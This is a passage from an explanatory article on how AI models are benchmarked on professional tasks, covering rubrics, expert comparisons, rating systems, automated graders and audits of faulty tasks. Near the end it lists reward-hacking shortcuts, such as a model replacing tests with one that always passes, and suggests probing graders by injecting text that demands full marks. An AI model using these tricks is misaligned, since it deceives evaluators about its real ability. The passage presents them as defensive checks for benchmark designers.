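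*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, compared with 48,562 in HealthBench. Each criterion must be either true or false of a reply, test only one thing and contain all the information a grader needs. Together, the criteria should cover everything a perfect reply would contain, without penalising any mistake twice.

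To keep the weights consistent, authors first choose one of six levels of importance and then a weight from that level's range. Essentials get +8 to +10, optional extras get +1 to +3, and errors that make a reply invalid or harmful get −8 to −10. One criterion penalises a reply for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of each set, they scored 0.39 and 0.37. Results for groups of related criteria can be more useful than these totals. On advanced corporate and international tax law, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

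When comparing groups of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula that scores the worst possible reply as zero. In the chest-pain example, it would raise Reply A to 80% and Reply B to 13%. A blank reply would get 33% for avoiding the penalty, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as accurate and relevant. That is good evidence for the individual criteria, but a list of sound criteria can still be incomplete or too rigid. In a published example about a bank running short of liquid assets, one criterion worth ten points requires four named steps, so a reply that gives three earns none of the ten points. Combining four steps in one criterion fits poorly with the rule that a criterion should test one thing.

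### Deriving criteria from finished work

Experts who write criteria may forget standards that they and their colleagues take for granted. Brokers' research reports, for example, always include a section on risks, even when the request doesn't mention one. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such standards from finished work. They collected 1,723 public documents by practitioners in 57 financial occupations in China, with at least 20 per occupation. A language model listed the professional standards visible in each document, kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents, and turned them into weighted criteria.

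To test the method, they had a model write rubrics of the same size from the task instructions alone. They then measured how many of the standards in other documents of the same type each rubric covered:

| Occupations | Criteria from documents | Criteria from instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 that produce familiar kinds of document, such as research reports | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| 27 that produce specialised documents, such as regulatory filings | 99.1% | 78.0% |

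Finished documents therefore helped mainly where the model knew little about the conventions. But a model also extracted the standards used in this test, and no practitioners reviewed them. The results show that the criteria recur in similar documents, but not that professionals consider them important. A 60% cutoff can keep common boilerplate and discard a rare feature that makes a report excellent.

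The researchers also scored professionals' documents and the work of three AI systems on 20 tasks. They used criteria from other documents, because a document would almost certainly win under a rubric based on it. The professionals' work averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the AI systems' work 69.6 to 70.3, with overlapping margins of error. Even the professionals lost about a quarter of the points, so acceptable work probably doesn't have to meet every common standard.

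### Average criteria met and full pass rate

A suite can report the average share of criteria a model meets, or the full pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses both for GDP.pdf, a suite of 100 tasks about long professional documents with 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If a model meets each of $k$ criteria with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, its full pass rate is

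$$F = p^k$$

If each task has 13 criteria and failures are independent, a model that meets 90% of the criteria on average would fully pass 25% of tasks, and one that meets 95% would fully pass 51%. A modest improvement in the average can therefore double the full pass rate. In practice, failures tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so full pass rates are usually higher than this calculation predicts.

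The full pass rate suits work in which any error makes the result unusable. It is too strict when a rubric contains optional extras, because missing one counts as much as getting the main conclusion wrong. For the tax version of DAYJOB, Surge AI instead requires 95% of the rubric's points for a pass. Even so, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes only 10.8% of attempts. A threshold like this works only if a serious error loses more than 5% of the points.

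### How experts compare deliverables in GDPval

In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation receive the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They rank the deliverables and explain their rankings in writing. The process is slow, but Patwardhan and colleagues repeat it with three outputs per task and three experts per output, which limits the influence of a single unlucky attempt or eccentric grader.

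The graders saw filenames without model names, but the style and content of the files were unchanged, so the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured or penalised it.

The win-or-tie rate is

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

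Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate at launch, 47.6%. Because this rate counts every tie in the model's favor, a model equal to professionals would score above 50% whenever graders declared some ties. If they declared a tie in 20% of comparisons, the model and the professional would each win 40%, and the model's win-or-tie rate would be 60%. Counting a tie as half a win would put equality at 50%.

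Patwardhan and colleagues count ties this way when they measure how often graders agree. Two experts who judged the same output agreed 71% of the time, but they would have agreed 50% of the time by flipping coins, with no ties. Individual verdicts are quite unreliable, so the repeated grading is worthwhile.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

Win rates are enough when every model faces the same human work. When models face each other, a win over a strong opponent should count for more. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each model $A$ a rating $R_A$ such that

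$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, its rating should be about 100 points higher. A 200-point gap implies that A wins 76% of the time. Leaderboards usually call these Elo ratings, after the chess system, but traditional Elo updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects them.

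Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to fix one rating arbitrarily. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on AA-Briefcase, but sets a different model to 1600 on its version of GDPval, so a rating of 1600 on one can't be compared with 1600 on the other. The scale also has no absolute zero, so a model rated 2000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1000. Ratings only compare models with each other, so one model would rank first even if every deliverable were unusable.

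### One pair of memos, three methods

A bakery chain asks for a memo on whether to renew a shop's lease. The two memos and the rubric are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that the chain must give notice by 30 June | 10 | No | Yes |
| Gives the correct total cost | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the rent with nearby shops | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the repairs the tenant must pay for | 2 | Yes | No |
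| Names the source of each figure | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fits on one page | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Memo A meets five of the six criteria (83%) and Memo B meets four (67%), so A scores higher on the share of criteria met. They tie if only a full pass counts, because neither meets all six. Suppose three property managers then compare the memos, and B wins this pairwise comparison two to one. Two prefer B because missing the deadline would commit the chain to another five years, and one prefers A because its figures are easier to check.

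Weighting the criteria also puts B ahead, with 26 of 30 points (87%) to A's 20 (67%). This matches the managers' judgment, but only because the rubric's author anticipated how serious the missing deadline would be.

Over several tasks, the average score and the full pass rate can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that misses one of six criteria on every task averages 83% but has a full pass rate of zero. A model that meets all six criteria on half its tasks and three on the rest averages 75% but has a full pass rate of 50%.

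### AA-Briefcase: rubrics and comparisons together

AA-Briefcase's four projects are in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Artificial Analysis built them with experts from companies including Google and McKinsey. Each week of a project has two to five tasks, for a total of 91. The nearly 2,000 source files include exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. In later weeks, all models may receive the same standard version of earlier work. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that a model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later work.

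The scored tasks are private, but Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite* is a public example in which an investment firm is considering buying a stake in Aurora Eggs, a New Zealand egg producer. One rubric check requires a market overview to put Aurora's market share between 17% and 19%. The share is given as 15% in an early Slack message, but an industry expert later puts it at 18%. A model that uses the first figure or averages the two fails the check.

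That check has three further conditions, including that the overview ranks Aurora second in the market. Another check covers both the firm's ban on recommending a deal at this stage and its American spelling rule. If the private checks also combine several conditions, they are harder to pass than PRBench's single-point criteria, and a low full pass rate is less surprising.

The other checks compare two models' deliverables. For analysis, graders consider factors such as the range of sources and how well the deliverable explains where its figures come from. For presentation, they consider spacing and legibility, and a deliverable with overlapping shapes almost always loses. The graders are AI models, and their accuracy needs separate testing.

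Artificial Analysis combines rubric results, analysis and presentation into one rating by turning the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches. This puts all three on the same scale, but the combined rating no longer shows how many criteria a model met.

When the suite came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the task instructions, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked some requirements.

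The current version, 1.1, has a new method of calculating ratings that allows for unreliable judges. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in early December 2026, these were the top three models and the best from each of the next four developers, all at their highest listed effort settings:

| Model | Rating | Implied share of wins for the top model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | – |
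| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | 54% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1729 | 62% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1697 | 66% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1685 | 67% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 69% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the gaps. By this formula, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would beat the reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, about 99% of the time, but that win rate doesn't show whether Sonnet fully passes 3% of the tasks or 30%. The order of the top two is uncertain because their margins of error, about 10 points each way, overlap.

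### Do rubrics miss overall quality?

A memo can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be confusing, contradict itself or contain an invented fact that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. Designers can check for invented facts separately. In its version of a legal suite by the AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each deliverable against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material fabrication.

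Clarity and judgement are harder to score. Akyürek and colleagues want criteria on which most readers would agree, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues reject descriptions such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because they give graders nothing definite to check. These rules make marking more consistent, but they exclude some of the qualities that distinguish an excellent memo from an adequate one. This is a weakness for work where style or judgement matters a lot.

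Rubrics could also reward a model for including everything that might earn a point. The evidence is mixed. Some models in PRBench wrote replies nearly twice as long as the best-scoring ones, so length alone didn't guarantee a high score. Artificial Analysis still adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

One advantage of rubrics is that they show developers what went wrong. Akyürek and colleagues criticise public voting sites for producing scores that are noisy, subjective and hard to interpret. This criticism applies less to GDPval, where the voters are experts who explain their choices.

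### Do comparisons reward polish?

GDPval's results give this objection some support. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues found that its win rate rose by 5 percentage points with the prompt that removed the black squares from its PDFs. That prompt also told it to check that its work was correct, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

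A client can't use a chart that runs off the page, so appearance is arguably part of the job. The experts also considered more than appearance, since Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for failing to follow instructions. But a single verdict doesn't show how much each quality counted.

AA-Briefcase rates work separately on rubric checks, analysis and presentation. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 led on the first two but not on presentation. Because the ratings are separate, a company that edits every document before sending it could give more weight to rubric checks and analysis.

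A comparison also doesn't show how bad the losing deliverable was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, which covers insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better after all. A hospital would need these severity ratings as well as the win rate, because one dangerous diagnosis outweighs many slightly better reports.

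## Checking automated graders against experts

Grading each model on GDPval takes roughly a year of one expert's working time. OpenAI can do that for a major release, but no developer can do it every week to compare versions of a model. Grading with rubrics also takes a lot of labour. MKA, a Google DeepMind suite of 200 professional tasks involving drawings, scans, charts and maps, has 14,284 criteria to check for every model. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had another AI model, an automated grader, check them.

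### What an automated grader does

The grader in MKA is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It receives the original request, the rubric, the submitted files and the tested model's final message. It can view pages as images to check the layout, and run code to read content that images don't show, such as spreadsheet formulas. For each criterion, it returns a pass or fail, a justification and the names of the files it relied on. The verdicts combine into a weighted score.

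The grader has no access to the web or the task's input files, so each criterion has to state the expected value and how far an answer may differ from it.

GDPval's experimental grader, based on GPT-5, has a harder task because it must compare whole deliverables, as the experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python, and the grader also had trouble with non-speech audio.

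### Agreement and chance

The simplest test of a grader is raw agreement, the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict as an expert. GDPval's grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Coin flips would give 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin (16 points compared with 21).

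When most work fails, chance agreement is far above 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which compares an automated grader of coding agents with human annotators, defines it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In these invented examples, an expert and a grader each judge 200 deliverables:

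| Example | Both accept | Only expert accepts | Only grader accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard suite, grader rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 190 | 95% | 0 |
| Hard suite, grader finds half the good work | 5 | 5 | 5 | 185 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Half the work is good | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95% | 0.90 |

The first grader is useless, yet it has the same raw agreement as the third.

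The Remote Labor Index is an example of this problem. Mazeika and colleagues report over 94% agreement between human evaluators, but the best AI agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators probably weren't guessing, but agreement on the few successful projects would be better evidence of that.

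MKA offers stronger evidence for automated grading. Three experts graded one deliverable from each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had made it. The automated grader agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. To balance passes and failures, Singh and colleagues had removed some of the criteria that deliverables passed, so the agreement isn't high merely because most verdicts were passes.

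The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of the criteria, which shows that these criteria leave little room for judgement. Marking such a rubric accurately is only useful if the rubric captures what matters. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and found them insufficient, especially for design.

Agreement on single criteria can also overstate agreement on whole answers. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks in finance, law and other fields, and used two AI graders, with a third to settle disagreements. On 60 answers, the graders' rulings matched human reviewers' on 96.7% of the criteria. But a finance task has about 20 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass, so one wrong ruling can change the result.

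Experts should also grade the work before they see the automated grade. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, independent human scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the work in the same order. The automated grader was also 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. Yet when annotators saw the automated scores afterwards, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Independent human graders differed from each other about as much as they differed from the automated grader, so part of the disagreement reflects how subjective the work is.

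### The Remote Labor Index experiment

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a July 2026 test of whether an automated grader could replace the index's human evaluators. The grader was an AI agent that opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The researchers calibrated it on four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these models' projects, so the researchers set a threshold at which the grader accepted about the same share. They then applied the grader to two newer models with the same threshold:

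| Model | Human pass rate | Automated pass rate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

If the rates cover all 240 projects, human evaluators accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and the automated grader accepted 43, or about 18%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. The highest rate from human evaluators at the time was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, so a leaderboard that mixed human and automated grades would have put GPT-5.5 above Fable 5.

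The grader ranked the models well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and put both new models far above the older ones. This is encouraging, but a correlation based on so few models is imprecise.

The Center for AI Safety argues that the grader failed because judging a deliverable takes the same software skills as making it. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. To detect this, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, which is hard for an AI that can't operate 3D software reliably.

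This explanation is plausible, but one example can't show how many of the wrong acceptances had this cause. The calibration may have contributed too, because it matched the overall pass rate. A grader can match that rate and still accept the wrong projects if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equal in number.

Newer graders may be better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models under test are also improving and may produce work whose faults are harder to spot.

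### Correcting the pass rate

If a grader's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $f$ the share of bad work that the grader accepts (the false-positive rate) and $m$ the share of good work that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The observed pass rate $a$ consists of good work rightly accepted and bad work wrongly accepted:

$$a = \theta(1-m) + (1-\theta)f$$

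Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{a-f}{1-f-m}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of incorrect answers ($f = 0.30$) and fails 10% of correct ones ($m = 0.10$). If it passes 48% of all answers, the true rate is (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 30%. This grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. If it passed only 30% of all answers, the corrected rate would be zero, because false positives alone could account for all the passes. People would need to grade about 200 answers to get the margin of error on the corrected rate below 10 points from end to end.

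The formula assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, and acknowledges that its correction assumes the same rates hold for 65,704 pairs. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true pass rate changes, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is good.

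That condition failed in the Remote Labor Index experiment. For the earlier models, the grader's false-positive rate was at most 3.4% (3.3 / 96.7), even if every project it accepted was bad. For GPT-5.5, even if the grader accepted all the good projects, it must also have accepted bad ones amounting to 11.65% of the total. Since 93.75% of the projects were bad, its false-positive rate was at least 12.4%, more than three times the rate for the earlier models.

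Applying the old error rates to the new model could make the estimate even worse. Suppose the grader had rejected half of the earlier models' good projects. To match their 3.3% pass rate, it must have accepted 1.7% of the bad ones. With these rates, the correction for GPT-5.5 is

$$\theta = \frac{0.179-0.017}{1-0.017-0.50} \approx 0.34$$

The human pass rate was 6.25%, so the corrected estimate of 34% is much further off than the raw 17.9%.

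Automated grading can rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

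Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with margins of error. Large differences in these rates between models are a warning sign, but small ones don't guarantee a correct result. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal and the error rates looked similar, the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

### Length and self-preference

Biases can make a grader's error rates differ between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) describes length bias, a tendency to favour longer text regardless of its quality. AI graders seem to be more sensitive to length than people are. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their ratings of a reply's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This doesn't show that AI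 graders reward length, because the raters were judging verbosity, not quality. To limit length bias, OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, which it grades with GPT-5.4.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The bias can extend to related models. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's grader agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, and linked this to self-preference. But experts also agreed less with each other about capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, so bias may explain only part of the grader's lower agreement with experts.

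A model may prefer its own answers because of bias or because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites 2025 research that used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. It also cites a 2026 study that found graders preferred answers from models in their own family even when they used rubrics.

Gemini 3 Flash was both the grader and the top scorer when APEX-Agents launched. Its score could be entirely deserved, but readers can't tell whether it favoured its own answers unless a model from another family grades the same ones. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, chose an OpenAI grader to avoid favouring Gemini. They saw no sign that the grader favoured its own family, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one, because Astra might have scored even lower with another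 grader.

Using several graders, as Chen and colleagues do, reduces the influence of any one model's quirks but doesn't remove biases that all the graders share.

### Combining expert and automated grades

Instead of relying on old error rates, a tester can have experts grade a random sample of each new model's work. One way to combine their grades with automated ones is prediction-powered inference:

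$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(a_{\text{rest}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the experts' pass rate on the sample, $a_{\text{sample}}$ is the grader's pass rate on the same sample, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ is its pass rate on everything else. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the automated grades count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased.

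In an invented example, a model produces 1,100 deliverables, and experts grade 100 of them and accept six. The automated grader accepts 17 of the same 100, including five of those six, and 18% of the other 1,000. With a weight of 0.25, which is close to the best value here, the estimated expert acceptance rate is 6% + 0.25 × (18% − 17%), or 6.25%. Its standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the expert grades alone, so the automated grades improve precision only about as much as 20 more expert grades would. With a weight of 1, the standard error would rise to 3.6 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the grader.

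A more accurate grader would save more expert time. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction, given unlimited automated grades, works better than scoring the test directly with the same number of human grades. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad work, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the work passes. Their formula implies that if only 5% passes, it must be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, though even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a suite that is easier to grade.

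Prediction-powered inference was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it doesn't fully correct for a poor grader. On the biology questions, it correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 4.8.

Researchers are also looking for ways to learn more from the same expert sample. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of chatbot comparisons, so the paper trains a second model to predict when they will agree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets testers use the results so far to choose which pairs of models people should compare next. For data analysis, *Grading the Grader* (2026) found that a quick human review of short excerpts matched the final human verdict 89% of the time.

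### When automated grades are enough

If the error rates are the same for models A and B, subtracting one observed pass rate from the other gives

$$a_A-a_B=(1-f-m)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

The grader then shrinks the gap between models but keeps their order, as long as $f+m$ is below 1. A developer can therefore rank models without knowing the exact error rates, if these rates are similar for all the models and the gaps are larger than the remaining uncertainty. Similar error rates are most plausible for closely related systems, such as two versions of the same model with different prompts. Assuming them is riskier for models from different families, or when one model comes from the grader's own family.

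A claim that a model can complete 18% of freelance projects also depends on the size of the automated grader's errors. Supporting it requires experts to grade a random sample of that model's own work, and a new sample for each new model.

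## Finding faulty, leaked and outdated tasks

A grader can match experts on every criterion and still produce a misleading score if the reference answer or the criteria are wrong. Designers therefore have to test the tasks too, before release and for as long as people use the suite.

### Five checks before release

A thorough check of a new task has five steps:

1. An expert who didn't write the task checks the request, the files and the reference answer.
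2. Another person does the task without seeing the reference answer.
3. Reviewers look for other answers that a competent professional could defend.
4. A tester tries to pass without doing the work, for example by submitting an empty file.
5. Once many models have attempted the task, the designer checks whether better models are more likely to pass it.

This order avoids paying for model runs on tasks an expert would reject after one reading. Many suites do only some of this. GDPval, for example, had at least three human reviews per task, but the number of reviews matters less than whether the reviewers verify the answer.

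### Expert review and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a suite of 2,500 difficult academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question could enter review only if leading models failed it, with an allowance for one lucky guess on multiple-choice questions. About 13,000 questions qualified. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked that the questions followed the guidelines, but didn't have to verify each solution in full.

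Keeping only the questions that models fail makes wrong reference answers more common. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong reference answers. If models solve 80 of the 95 sound questions, the filter keeps the other 15. It also keeps all five faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 25%.

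*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 chemistry and biology questions using an AI literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

The suite's creators reported lower figures. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with problems like those found, and repeated the exercise with 200 others. Phan and colleagues estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set's answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The rule for flagging questions therefore explains much of the gap with FutureHouse's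 figure. Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can't look them up. Those answers may well be right, but the suite's users can't confirm them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some corrections affect only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of the two gains (9.95 / 38.04) implies that about 26% of the text-only questions had such a change.

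Seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points overall, and none overtook another. In this case, the errors distorted the models' scores more than their ranking. They also made the models look more overconfident. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the improvement may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspect questions and suggest corrections.

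### Trial solutions and JobBench's 95.4%

A reviewer who has read the reference answer can easily miss that the request omits a necessary fact, but someone who has to do the task will notice. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues had engineers try each task and return it to the expert if they found gaps. A committee then checked that the scoring limits were neither impossibly narrow nor too permissive.

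To trial JobBench's tasks, Li and colleagues ran several AI models on each one many times and kept a task only if the runs together met more than 90% of its criteria. After this and two earlier checks, 71% of the candidate tasks remained. In the final suite, the runs together met 95.4% of the criteria.

This is useful evidence that few criteria are impossible to meet or depend on information that the model can't obtain. But the selection rule guaranteed a figure above 90%. The figure is also weak evidence of how well any one model does the work, since different runs may have met different criteria. The best system at launch scored 45.9% on the main set.

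Nor does it prove that the criteria are correct. A model can meet a criterion that contains a mistake if it makes the same mistake, and an automated grader can pass work that doesn't meet the criterion. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, the chance that an impossible criterion passes at least once in 30 independent runs is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

Some of the 4.6% of criteria that no run met may also be sound but too hard for current models. The same filter would have removed a sound task if no model could do most of it. Having human experts try the tasks avoids that problem but costs much more.

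### Looking for other defensible answers

One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. Both answers seem defensible unless the question specifies theory or practice.

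When reviewers find a second good answer, they can add the missing assumption, accept both answers or drop the task. Professional tasks are likely to need this more often than mathematics questions. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept as released, they could classify most mathematics answers as right or wrong, but at least two-thirds of the answers in engineering and the humanities remained undecided. If competent professionals would still disagree after reading the same files, the task probably needs a rubric or a comparison by several experts instead of a single reference answer.

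### Separating faults in the task from faults in the grader

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for suites in which models act through tools. It has ten checks on the tasks, further checks on the grading, and 13 on how developers report their results.

A task is valid if models can solve it when they have the target ability and not otherwise. The claim about the flooded kitchen would fail this test if the folder contained a later email with the correct decision, because a model could copy that decision. It would also fail if the folder omitted the policy's definition of "unoccupied", because even an excellent claims handler couldn't reach the intended answer.

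Grading is valid if good work passes and bad work doesn't. Suppose the grader searches the memo for the phrase "pay the claim". It would pass a memo that tells the insurer not to pay the claim, and fail a correct memo that recommends settling in full. The task itself would be sound, so the designer would only need to fix the grader.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular suites. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Most of the ten test software or computer use, so these counts don't show how common such faults are in suites of memos and spreadsheets. But many of the same mistakes are possible there. The examples below include CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity suite that Zhu and colleagues improved with the checklist:

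| Suite | How work could pass wrongly | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The model does nothing | 38% score |
| SWE-Lancer | The model replaces the tests with one that always passes | Up to 100% score |
| KernelBench | The program works only on the narrow range of inputs tested | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The model adds irrelevant text to its answer or, on some tasks, gives no answer | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
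| CVE-Bench, one type of attack | The model writes a command that never runs | Scores 32.5% too high |

The τ-bench result comes from intentionally impossible tasks, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The grader checks that the booking stays the same, so a model that never reads the request passes. An agent that does nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Such tasks are worth including because employees also have to turn down requests. The designer could fix them by requiring the model to look up the ticket and explain the refusal correctly.

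Testers should try several low-effort strategies: an empty submission, a random answer, a list of every possible answer, a copy of the input files, and an attempt to find or edit the reference answer. If an automated grader marks the work, they should also try submitting text that instructs it to award full marks. AutomationBench's all-or-nothing scoring already protects it against an empty submission.

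Unusual results can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to try. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, models consistently passed the tests for one type of attack. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a server that the models could reach directly, without carrying out the attack. Blocking that route reduced success rates by 10%.

### Checking each task's statistics

A task's pass rate shows how hard it is but not whether it separates good models from bad ones. That property is called item discrimination. A simple measure is the correlation between passing the task and scoring well on all the other tasks. The two-parameter item response model describes the same relationship as a curve. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ passes task $i$ is

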